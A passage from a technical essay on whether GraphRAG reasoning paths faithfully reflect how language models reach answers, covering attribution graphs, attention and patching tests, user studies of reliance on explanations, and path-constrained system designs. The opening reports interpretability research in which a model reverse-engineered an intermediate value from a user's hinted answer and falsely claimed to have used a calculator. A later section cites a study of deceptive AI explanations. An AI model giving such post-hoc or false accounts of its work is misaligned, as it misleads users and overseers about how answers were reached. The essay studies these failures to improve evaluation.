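In another of their cases, the model did write out its reasoning before the answer. It had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied this by 5 and got 4.

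According to the attribution graph, the 0.8 came from the user's answer, 4. Features for 4 and for dividing by 5 combined to produce it, so the model had worked backward from 4 to the intermediate value it needed, then presented that value as the result of a calculation. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one.

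They ran a similar prompt with a problem the model could solve, the square root of 0.64. The graph for that prompt showed a real calculation, and the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. When the user suggested no answer to the cosine problem, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and apparently guessed.

A supplied path usually ends in a candidate answer, so it could have the same effect as the user's suggestion. A model that can't work out why Busch Stadium is right could start from the end of the path and write steps that lead there. The steps would match the knowledge graph because the model had copied them from it. Nobody has yet shown this with an attribution graph of a GraphRAG prompt, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with systems that ask a model to explain an answer using the paths they supply.

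In the cosine case, the attribution graph doesn't explain why the model attended to the user's answer, because the method takes the original model's attention as given. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of the computation. An attribution graph that shows no influence from a hint or a triple is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

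### Attention to the triples in a prompt

The gap in attribution graphs is unfortunate for GraphRAG, because a model has to use attention to get a fact from its prompt. Some researchers have measured this attention directly. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, call their measure the path reliance degree:

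PRD = attention to the path's tokens − attention to all other tokens

The PRD averages attention over all layers, all attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention step) and all tokens of the answer. The path consists of the triples on the shortest routes from the question's entities to the right answer. If 85 per cent of the attention goes to these triples and 15 per cent elsewhere, the PRD is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70.

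The authors tested the measure on one-step questions about films, with up to about 20 triples in most prompts. The median PRD for 5,000 answers from Llama 2 7B was 0.727. Wrong answers came with slightly more attention to the path than correct ones. The authors interpret this as over-reliance on the path, though the effect was small (0.18 standard deviations). As a detector of wrong answers, the PRD was close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.55 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B.

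Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The researchers also measured how closely the model's activations for the answer resembled its activations for the relevant triples. High-PRD answers were wrong more often than low-PRD answers when the resemblance was strong (9.5 against 5.0 per cent), but less often when it was weak (10.9 against 22.2 per cent).

The paper's two internal measures together reached AUCs of only 0.66 and 0.67. Adding surface features of the answer, such as its length and number of commas, brought the full detector to 0.83 and 0.85.

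In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep more of the detail by recording how much attention each entity and relation receives from every attention head. They attach these numbers to the retrieved graph and train a graph neural network to predict whether the response contains a false or unsupported statement. Their detector did better than 15 others. They also labelled responses from Think-on-Graph and two similar systems by hand, and found that 29.65 per cent contained a false or unsupported statement even though the prompt included retrieved triples.

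In one of these, the model had to name a business conference sponsored by a company called PLS Inc. The triples listed MarketMakers as one, but the model chose Dealmakers Expo and wrote that it "sounds like a business-focused event". A reader could tell from that wording that the model was guessing, without seeing the attention scores.

Both methods predict whether an answer is wrong, which is useful, but neither tests whether the answer depends on the path. Attention to a triple shows that the model drew on the triple's tokens, but not what information it took from them or whether that information affected the answer. The model could recall a correct answer from memory and still attend heavily to the triple that confirms it.

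### Blocking and patching the route from a fact to the answer

Researchers can also block attention and see how the answer changes. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions about a text, blocking attention from the answer options to the text. Accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 86.1 to 59.0 per cent on one set of reading questions, but only from 97.8 to 93.7 per cent on SciQ, a set of science questions. So the model got much of the information it needed for the reading questions through this route. For SciQ, it either had learned most of the answers in training or got the information some other way.

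Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested where a model finds a fact such as "My dog's name is Pepper". The answer drew on the position in the prompt where the name appeared, and the position of the word "dog" held no copy of it. When Jumle removed the sentence and instead stored the fact as a fixed change to the activations, two Qwen3.5 models used it properly in at most 15 per cent of replies, compared with 96 to 98 per cent when the sentence was in the prompt. Stronger changes made them repeat the name over and over. This suggests that models draw on the original statement of a fact each time they use it, and that blocking or patching the activations at that position is a sensible test of whether an answer depends on the fact.

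These experiments used ordinary sentences, but the same interventions should work with triples. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) has a suitable design. It replaced the object of a fact in the prompt with the object of another fact of the same kind, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. For the Zagreb question, this would mean changing "euro" to "yen" in the prompt, restoring the activations for "euro" at that position, and checking which restored layers change the answer back.

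Swapping the triple in the text is a much easier way to find out whether the answer depends on it. Internal interventions are more useful when the model also writes out its reasoning, because they can separate two routes that the text can't. The euro in the final answer may come straight from the supplied triple, or from the sentence "Croatia uses the euro" that the model has just written. A developer with access to the weights could test this as follows:

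1. Let the model write its reasoning and stop it just before the answer.
2. Block attention from the answer to the supplied triples, and record how much the probability of "euro" falls.
3. Restore it, block attention from the answer to the written reasoning, and record the fall again.
4. Block both.
5. As a matched control, block the same number of unrelated tokens each time.

If only blocking the triples has an effect, the answer probably came from the supplied path and the written reasoning was a post-hoc rationalisation. If only blocking the reasoning has an effect, the answer came through the written steps. If neither has an effect alone but blocking both does, either route was enough to produce the answer. If the probability hardly changes even with both blocked, the model may have answered from memory, or the information may already have spread to other tokens, such as the line break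 before the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that models sometimes store important information on line breaks and punctuation, so the developer should repeat the test with those tokens blocked too.

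## Measuring how displayed reasoning affects readers' trust

Most users of a graph system see an answer such as "the euro" beside a path such as Zagreb → capital of → Croatia → currency → euro, and decide whether to believe it. They will never test the path by swapping a triple or blocking the model's attention. Seeing the path might help them catch wrong answers, or it might only make them accept more answers, both right and wrong. Finding out which requires an experiment on people.

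### The experiment

A developer collects some right and some wrong answers and has people accept or reject each one. One group sees only the answers, and a second sees the same answers with their paths. A third group, the matched control, should see the answers with placebo paths, made of true triples about the same entities that don't support the answer, such as (Zagreb, located on, Sava). If placebo paths raise acceptance as much as real ones, readers are responding to the presence of a path and not to its content. The participants must not already know the answers, and a small payment for each correct decision gives them a reason to read.

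The experiment measures reliance, which *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes from trust. Trust is an attitude, which people report in ratings, while reliance is what they do. Reliance is appropriate when someone accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Suppose a developer gets these invented results:

| | Answer only | Answer with path |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75% | 90% |
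| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 80% |

Let p be the share of the system's answers that are right, R the share of right answers that people accept, and W the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

appropriate decisions = p · R + (1 − p) · (1 − W)

The readers shown reasoning paths are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers has shrunk from 25 points to 10. Yet if the system is right 80 per cent of the time, appropriate decisions rise from 70 to 76 per cent, and the developer could report that paths improve decisions. Someone who accepted every answer unread would reach 80 per cent, more than either group. If the system were right only half the time, appropriate decisions would fall from 62.5 to 55 per cent. A study therefore has to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

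Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that this definition makes appropriate reliance depend on luck. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time and follows an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time has decided sensibly, even when the AI turns out to be wrong. They would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is more likely to be right than the person. This judges a person's strategy more fairly, but to measure whether a display helps people catch errors, researchers still have to count the errors they catch.

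### Explanations in prose

For *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran five versions of a fact-checking task with 16 crowdworkers in each. Each person judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third saw a verdict and short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs. Without help, people were right 59 per cent of the time. The paragraphs raised this to 73 per cent and the explanations to 74 per cent. People took one minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half with the paragraphs.

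The averages hide what happened when ChatGPT was wrong:

| What people saw | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

ChatGPT's prompt included retrieved passages, as in GraphRAG, but this didn't protect readers from wrong explanations. Some wrote that quotations from the passages had convinced them, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. By a rough calculation from these figures, explanations would lead to better decisions than the passages only if the model were right more than about 70 per cent of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78 per cent of the claims.

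It is less clear that the explanations caused the drop to 35 per cent. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the verdict alone could have caused it. The group that saw arguments for both sides got no verdict, which may be why it did better on these claims.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations and sources affect people's reliance on right and wrong answers. Each of the 308 participants answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta gave each person four right and four wrong answers, with or without a one-paragraph explanation and with or without three links to sources. The researchers generated each explanation by choosing the answer first and then telling ChatGPT to defend it.

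Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent and of wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. Acceptance of wrong answers was high even without an explanation, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The explanations gave participants little help in telling good justifications from bad ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the justification at 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

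Links without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers to 73.4 per cent and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 68.2 per cent. Adding an explanation to the links brought acceptance of wrong answers back up to 76.9 per cent.

Readers did notice contradictions. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, for example, put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. This comparison rests on three questions, but participants in Si and colleagues' study also caught wrong explanations most often by spotting a contradiction. A path that a program assembles from matching triples will seldom contradict itself, so its readers may lose one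 of the few warning signs they use.

Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked what they made of its answers. Nine of them took the answers as a more or less faithful account of how ChatGPT had reached them. Some got this impression from the step-by-step form, and others from the sources.

### Length and falsehood

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether longer explanations are more convincing. Its 301 participants estimated the probability that a model's answer to an exam or trivia question was right. Some explanations were around 100 words long, some were about 25 or 30, and some gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC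 (here the chance that someone has more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one) was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low probability, people's estimates became more accurate. This suggests showing a confidence score beside the path in a graph system. The benefit may be small, though, since the participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. It is also unknown whether a three-hop path inspires more confidence than a one-hop path, as a long paragraph does compared with a short one.

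In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half the verdicts were false. Some participants saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw a sentence or two of explanation by GPT-3. False verdicts raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more when they came with an explanation. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people from this effect.

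Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, but one of their published examples makes this comparison doubtful. They label the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. If other trivia items have the same fault, some "deceptive" explanations persuaded people because they were true.

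Their most useful result for graph systems is that people found explanations less credible when the explanations didn't support the verdict, even when the verdict was deceptive. Readers may therefore notice an obviously irrelevant path, such as the one in which Denmark is a neighbour of Germany because both are in Eurasia. A false triple in a chain that otherwise fits is probably harder to notice.

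### Visible reasoning traces

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a reasoning model's traces on high-school graduates, using maths and science problems from an Indian entrance exam that few of them could solve. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1. There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, and the others also saw the full trace, a summary of it, an explanation arguing for the answer, or an explanation arguing both for and against it. The table puts their results beside Kim and colleagues', with the rate for the bare answer first in each cell:

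| Study | Added to the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 67 → 78% | 78 → 83% |
| Kim and colleagues | Links to sources | 67 → 73% | 78 → 68% |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation and links | 67 → 80% | 78 → 77% |
| Palod and colleagues | Full reasoning trace | 60 → 75% | 54 → 54% |
| Palod and colleagues | Summary of the trace | 60 → 66% | 54 → 51% |
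| Palod and colleagues | One-sided explanation | 60 → 74% | 54 → 58% |
| Palod and colleagues | Two-sided explanation | 60 → 68% | 54 → 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade users "regardless of their correctness" and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures, however, show that the trace also helped. It raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points, left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, and tied with the two-sided explanation for the most correct judgements, at 60.4 per cent. Every format they tested increased acceptance of right answers relative to wrong ones. But the one-sided explanations and the traces didn't reduce the number of wrong answers that people accepted, which matters most when errors can cause serious harm.

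Each of Palod and colleagues' percentages is based on about 100 judgements, so it could easily be off by 10 points. To detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in how often readers accept wrong answers, a developer needs roughly 400 judgements of wrong answers in each group, and more if each person makes several.

Participants also said whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written after the answer was fixed, but for only 56.5 per cent of the actual traces. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers, and 44 per cent of the answers they accepted were wrong.

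Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in written reasoning to see which ones readers catch. Each of 800 people read one model's moral judgement about a picture and a short text, with the reasoning behind it, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They reported an error in 69.0 per cent of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself, 66.3 per cent where it included an invented detail, and 39.4 per cent where it left out an important step. They also reported an error in 15.5 per cent of cases where there was none. A confident tone, with words like "obvious", made people less likely to report an error.

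Readers of graph paths may well miss the same kind of error. Automated checks on a path look for invented facts and broken chains, which resemble the errors that readers catch fairly well without help. Omissions, like the missing nationality in the path to Tom Hooper, are harder for both readers and automated checks to catch. Park and colleagues' participants were looking for errors because the researchers had asked about them, so people reading normally probably miss more.

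### Studies with graph paths

All of these experiments used prose or links. Researchers have also run user studies with graph explanations, but mostly to find out which ones people like. In *KGExplainer* (2024), people chose the best of four explanations for family relationships that a model had predicted, and 65 of 78 choices went to the developers' own system. The survey asked which explanation best showed why the model had made the prediction, but respondents had no way of knowing why, so they could only pick the most plausible one. In *Path-based summary explanations for graph recommenders* (2024), 30 students compared explanations for recommendations, and 78.67 per cent preferred a small summary graph to separate paths. *GraphXAIN* (2024) had 20 machine-learning practitioners rate explanations of graph models and counted convincingness as a merit. Raman and colleagues' raters also judged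 the paths themselves and didn't use them to make decisions.

Two studies come closer. *LLM4Trust* (2026) asked 20 volunteers how far one member of an online community trusts another, based on a graph of such relationships. It compared their accuracy with and without a model's written reasoning. But the researchers hid the model's final answer to encourage careful reading, so participants had no answer to accept or reject. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025), 14 practitioners used a language model to query Wikidata and a cybersecurity graph, with the results displayed visually. The researchers asked participants how confident they were in the answers but told them nobody would grade their correctness. Three of the 14 had also helped with the system's early development.

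No published study appears to have compared how often people accept the same right and wrong answers with and without a knowledge-graph path. A developer who says that paths help users judge answers is extrapolating from studies of prose explanations.

### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations can help only when they let people verify the answer. In their example, an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit. People can check this only by solving the maze, unless the AI also draws the route, in which case they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. For many hard problems in computer science, finding a solution likewise takes far longer than checking one.

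Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when the person saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score, without an explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

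Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits was the true exit of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the AI's suggestion, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

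The researchers expected people to weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong, and most of the results fit this:

- On small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, where solving the problem alone was hard work, it reduced mistaken acceptance.
- Writing the same route out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than showing no route.
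- When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

This is the best evidence that showing readers a path can help them, and it contradicts the view that people always defer to the explanations they see. It also suggests that in graph systems, a path's layout matters as well as its content. A line of raw Freebase relation names may be more like the written directions than the highlighted route.

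Fok and Weld also say that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. People often reach a conclusion by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification is still useful if someone else can check it. If a model answers "the euro" from memory and the system displays a correct path with good sources, the reader can confirm the answer without knowing how the model reached it.

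### What a reader can check in a short path

For the Zagreb question, a short path with links meets Fok and Weld's condition. They name factual questions with answers in a trusted source as one of the rare cases where an extract is enough to verify the answer. A reader who knows that Zagreb is in Croatia needs to follow only one link, preferably to the sentence on a central bank's page that gives the currency. A link to the graph's own entry for Croatia doesn't help verify the answer, because the entry only repeats the triple.

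In Kim and colleagues' experiment, though, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but opened none. People who click may be more careful, so opening the links may not explain the whole difference. Even those who clicked usually answered incorrectly, although the sources were generally accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* also cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support the claim.

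A false triple in a graph path looks exactly like a true one. If the graph still lists the kuna as Croatia's currency, the path to the kuna looks as valid as a path to the euro would. Readers can find the error only by checking the source, and an old source may contain the same error.

Other questions need more than one path. Fok and Weld give the example of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. A valid route to one exit doesn't show that the others are further away, so Fok and Weld expect an explanation to help only if it gives the shortest route to all three. The 1946 World Series question has the same problem, since a reader can confirm every step to Busch Stadium without learning of the matching path to Roger Dean Stadium. The system could display both paths, like a two-sided explanation. Questions with "only", "most" or "how many" are harder still, because checking the answers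 requires knowing that the graph is complete.

A faulty reasoning path doesn't show that the answer is wrong, either. Denmark does border Germany, even if the path to that answer is mistaken about what Eurasia contains. A reader who spots the mistake may reject a correct answer, or may have to work out the answer alone.

The reader also can't check whether the model used the path. This matters mainly for answers the reader hasn't verified. Suppose someone checks ten answers about currencies, finds ten sound paths and stops checking. If the model took those answers from the graph, the reader has a fair reason to expect the next path to be sound too. But if it took them from memory and the paths happened to agree, the ten checks are little evidence that it will be right about a country that has changed its currency since the model was trained. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations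 may help people learn over time what an AI can do, and they see a role for explanations in audits. An auditor who checks a sample of paths to decide whether to trust the rest therefore needs the swap test as well.

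## Building systems whose answers must follow the displayed path

Most graph systems let the model ignore the path in its prompt, which is why an auditor needs a swap test. Developers can limit this. The weakest way is to tell the model to follow the path, and the strongest is to have a program work out the answer. Stronger designs prevent more answers from memory, but they need more preparation or leave more questions unanswered.

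### Instructions to use only the supplied facts

An instruction to answer only from the displayed path takes one sentence and can be used with any model, including closed ones. It does change behaviour: Canedo's strict prompt made models mostly decline to answer when the right triples were missing. But nothing enforces the instruction, and a model that answers from memory can still appear to have followed it.

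Canedo's comparison of strict and permissive prompts failed because of problems with the scoring, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost by requiring a model to follow the displayed path. The loss of coverage is clearer, because a model that follows this rule declines questions it could have answered correctly when the graph has a gap.

Extra rules around the prompt have the same weakness, because the model still writes the answer itself. This is true when GRACE's abstention gate stops an answer that the graph doesn't support, and when a system requires an agent to submit its evidence before it answers.

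### Paths that have to exist in the graph

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* uses this to control what the model writes:

1. A program collects every path of up to two hops from the entity in the question.
2. It writes the paths out as text and merges those that begin the same way into a prefix tree.
3. A small model, fine-tuned for the task, writes a path. At each token, the program sets the probability of everything that would leave the tree to zero.
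4. Once the path is complete, the program lifts the restriction and the small model writes a tentative answer.
5. The small model produces ten paths with tentative answers in this way. A general model such as ChatGPT reads all ten and writes the final answer, with no restriction.

For the Paris question, the tree might hold these paths:

- Paris → capital of → France → currency → euro
- Paris → capital of → France → official language → French
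- Paris → located on → Seine

After "Paris → capital of → France", the small model can continue only with "currency" or "official language". It can't invent a relation, and after "currency" it can't write "yen". As a formula,

P(path, answer | question) = P(answer | question, path) × ∏ P(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens) · C(tokenᵢ)

where the product runs over the tokens of the path, and C is 1 for a token that stays in the tree and 0 for any other. The restriction C applies only to the path. The first factor, which covers the answer, is the same kind of term as in the equation for Reasoning on Graphs, and it can still have the same value for every path.

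The design guarantees only that the path exists in the graph. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* reports that 100 per cent of its reasoning is faithful, meaning that every correct answer came with a path that exists in the graph, but the restriction makes any other result impossible.

In the comparison run without the restriction, only 62.4 per cent of the correct answers on WebQSP and 48.1 per cent on CWQ came with a real path. Yet the share of CWQ questions answered correctly hardly changed, which suggests that many of the correct answers there didn't depend on the path.

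One published example shows how this can happen. When asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the unrestricted model wrote the path JaMarcus Russell → place of birth → Tampa, but correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". With the restriction on, the path ended in Mobile and the model answered "Mobile". The restriction corrected the path to match an answer the model already got right without it.

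The unrestricted final step also accounts for much of the system's performance. When the researchers removed the general model and used the small model's tentative answers instead, F1 fell from 73.2 to 57.0 on WebQSP and from 60.9 to 39.4 on CWQ, mainly because the small model proposed too many wrong answers. The general model therefore chooses among the candidates, and the displayed paths don't show how. It may not need the paths, since its prompt also contains the tentative answers. A developer could test this by changing the last entity in the paths but not the tentative answers, and then changing the answers but not the paths.

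A path can exist in the graph and still not support the answer. For the question about Justin Bieber's brother, the model writes Justin Bieber → parents → Jeremy Bieber → children → Jaxon Bieber, but the same relations also lead to any sister and to Justin himself. The tree also has no branch for "there is no suitable path", so the small model has to write a path even when none is suitable. When it was asked who plays Ken Barlow in *Coronation Street* and the graph did not include the actor, it wrote a path from the programme to its creator to a character he created, and the system answered "Ken Barlow".

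The design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. With ChatGPT as the general model, it gave at least one correct answer to 92.6 per cent of WebQSP questions and 72.7 per cent of CWQ questions, with only two model calls per question. But it depends on fine-tuning the path writer. Without that, the WebQSP figure fell to 28.3 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 38.5 per cent with a 70-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning the smaller model took about 14.5 hours on two data-centre GPUs. The developer also needs control over the path writer's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't offer. F1 on CWQ fell from 62.4 for two-hop questions to 43.8 for those needing more hops, no doubt partly because the tree stops at two hops.

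### Restricting one triple at a time

Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Decoding on Graphs*, apply the restriction to shorter stretches of text and need no fine-tuning. The prompt contains the whole graph, and the model alternates between writing a triple and writing a sentence of its own about it. The program restricts only the triples. Each must exist in the graph and share an entity with the question or an earlier triple. The researchers call a chain that meets both conditions well-formed. After (Paris, capital of, France), the model can write any triple in the graph about Paris or France, but not one about Croatia.

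This format can represent reasoning that branches or runs backwards along a relation better than a single path can. But it doesn't restrict the sentences between the triples or the final answer. A model could write (France, currency, euro) and continue, "This tells us that France uses the franc."

The researchers tested the same prompt with and without the restriction, which is a well-matched comparison. On 2Wikimultihop, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, 11 to 20 per cent of the triples from three small open models broke the rules without the restriction. The restriction brought this to zero and raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.1 points. On WebQSP and CWQ, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.4 points. Better chains therefore help a little, but most answers were right or wrong with or without the restriction.

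None of this tests whether the answer depends on the path, and the choice of questions removed the cases where that dependence was most likely to fail. Li and colleagues dropped the questions whose graph didn't contain the answer, because they had found that the models then fell back on their own knowledge. This left 2,617 questions from CWQ, whose full test set has about 3,500. The method's restriction evidently doesn't stop a model from answering from memory when the graph has a gap, and real graphs have many gaps. The method also needs a prompt long enough for the whole graph (up to about 120 triples in the Freebase tests), and it runs more slowly than ordinary step-by-step prompting.

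### Letting a program produce the answer

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) takes the final answer away from the model. The model translates the question into a chain that mixes plain language with code, in Python, in the logic language Datalog or in a planning language. An interpreter or planner then runs the code, and its output is the answer. For the Paris question, the model might write:

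- country = the entity that Paris is the capital of
- answer = the currency of that country

If someone changes "currency" to "official language" in the second line, the answer changes to "French". We know this without an experiment because the system gets its answer only by running the code. The plain-language half of the chain breaks the question into smaller ones for the reader, but the interpreter doesn't run it, so a comment can describe one calculation while the code does another.

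The guarantee also doesn't cover where the facts in the code came from. A model could write the single line `answer = "euro"`, and the interpreter would print it. The answer would follow from the displayed program but come entirely from the model's parametric knowledge. Developers of a graph system should therefore reject programs that contain the answer as a constant and require every fact to come from a lookup in the graph.

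According to the abstract of *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, running the code gave more accurate answers than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on nine of ten benchmarks, with relative gains of 5.5 per cent on multi-hop questions and 21.4 per cent on questions about relationships. Many questions can't be written as code, though, so the method doesn't suit them.

The translation is the weak point. *Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logic puzzles, describes its reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition is unnecessary in the sense of "faithful" used here, because a solver given the wrong problem still computes its answer from exactly what the display shows, so the explanation is accurate even though the answer is wrong. Newer models still have translation errors. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) allows for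 them, and loosens the logical constraints when a translation doesn't lead to a single answer.

### Running a query on the graph

Compositional Chain-of-Relations, the system that Liu, Zhou and Wang developed, applies the same idea to knowledge graphs. It works like this:

1. Starting from the entity in the question, the program looks up which relations could come next. The model scores them and keeps the best three.
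2. After each relation, the model decides whether to continue, go back, stop, or hand over a condition that the chain hasn't dealt with yet.
3. The system turns the finished chain into a query and runs it on the graph, which gives a set of candidates.
4. If a condition is left over, the model builds a second chain for it. The final answers are the candidates that also satisfy this second chain.

One test question is which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" the athlete Nate Robinson played for. The first chain leads from Robinson to eight teams. The second follows the relation "fight song" and narrows these to one, Washington Huskies football. The new system used six model calls, while Think-on-Graph and another agent, Plan-on-Graph, both answered "University of Washington" from memory after 30 or more.

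When both chains work, the answer is whatever the graph returns, so correcting a triple in the graph corrects the answer regardless of what the model's weights contain. None of the designs above guarantees this.

But the system has two fallbacks. If the second chain fails, the model filters the candidates from memory. If the first chain fails, the model answers the whole question from memory. The table gives F1 and the knowledge-grounded rate, in which candidates filtered from memory count half, for GPT-4.1-mini:

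| System | WebQSP: F1 | WebQSP: grounded rate | CWQ: F1 | CWQ: grounded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no graph | 46.4 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 42.2 | 37.1 |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | 78.0 | 90.4 | 57.8 | 69.1 |

The rate of 69.1 doesn't mean that queries produced 69.1 per cent of the answers. Let s be the share of answers from completed queries, h the share filtered from memory and m the share from memory alone. Then

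s + 0.5h = 0.691 and s + h + m = 1

If the system never filtered candidates from memory, completed queries produced 69.1 per cent of the CWQ answers and memory alone produced 30.9 per cent. If it never answered from memory alone, completed queries produced 38.2 per cent and filtering candidates from memory produced 61.8 per cent. Completed queries therefore produced between 38 and 69 per cent of the CWQ answers, and between 81 and 90 per cent on the easier WebQSP. The program logs which fallback it used, so the three shares would be easy to publish and more useful than the average.

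These scores come from the logged route, and nobody tested whether changing the graph would change the answers. That matters little for completed queries, because the program can only return what the graph contains. It matters more for the middle category, where readers can't tell from the log how much of an answer came from the model's memory.

The second chain accounts for much of the grounding. Without it, the rate on CWQ fell from 69.1 to 49.8 and F1 from 57.8 to 52.0. A newer model also helped. On 500 CWQ questions with conditions attached, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4-mini raised the rate from 61.9 to 77.3, but raised the share of questions with a correct answer only from 68.4 to 70.2 per cent. The newer model changed where the answers came from much more than how many were right, and tracking accuracy alone would have missed this.

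With GPT-3.5-turbo, the query system gave at least one correct answer to 85.1 per cent of WebQSP questions and 66.0 per cent of CWQ questions, about 7 points lower on each than *Graph-constrained Reasoning* with ChatGPT. Its F1 was higher on WebQSP (77.9 against 73.2) and lower on CWQ (57.5 against 60.9). *Graph-constrained Reasoning* had the advantage of being fine-tuned on the benchmarks' training questions. The query system needs no training but makes more model calls, averaging 4.5 per question on WebQSP and 10.2 on CWQ.

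A developer who needs every answer to come from the graph can switch the fallbacks off and let the system decline to answer. On questions like those in CWQ, that would leave at least 31 per cent unanswered. As a compromise, the developer can keep the fallbacks and tell users which route produced each answer. For instance, the system could mark "the euro" as answered from the model's memory and show no path beside it.

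### Training a model to label its sources

When the model writes the answer itself, training can make it more likely to use the path but can't guarantee that it will. FRODO had a similar effect, making answers depend more on the written reasoning.

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *KG-TRACES*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write relation paths, full chains of triples and then an explanation with labels on every step. The labels indicate whether the step came from the graph or was inferred from the model's own knowledge, and whether it was essential to the answer. Readers need these labels when an explanation mixes the two sources, but the labels help only if they are accurate.

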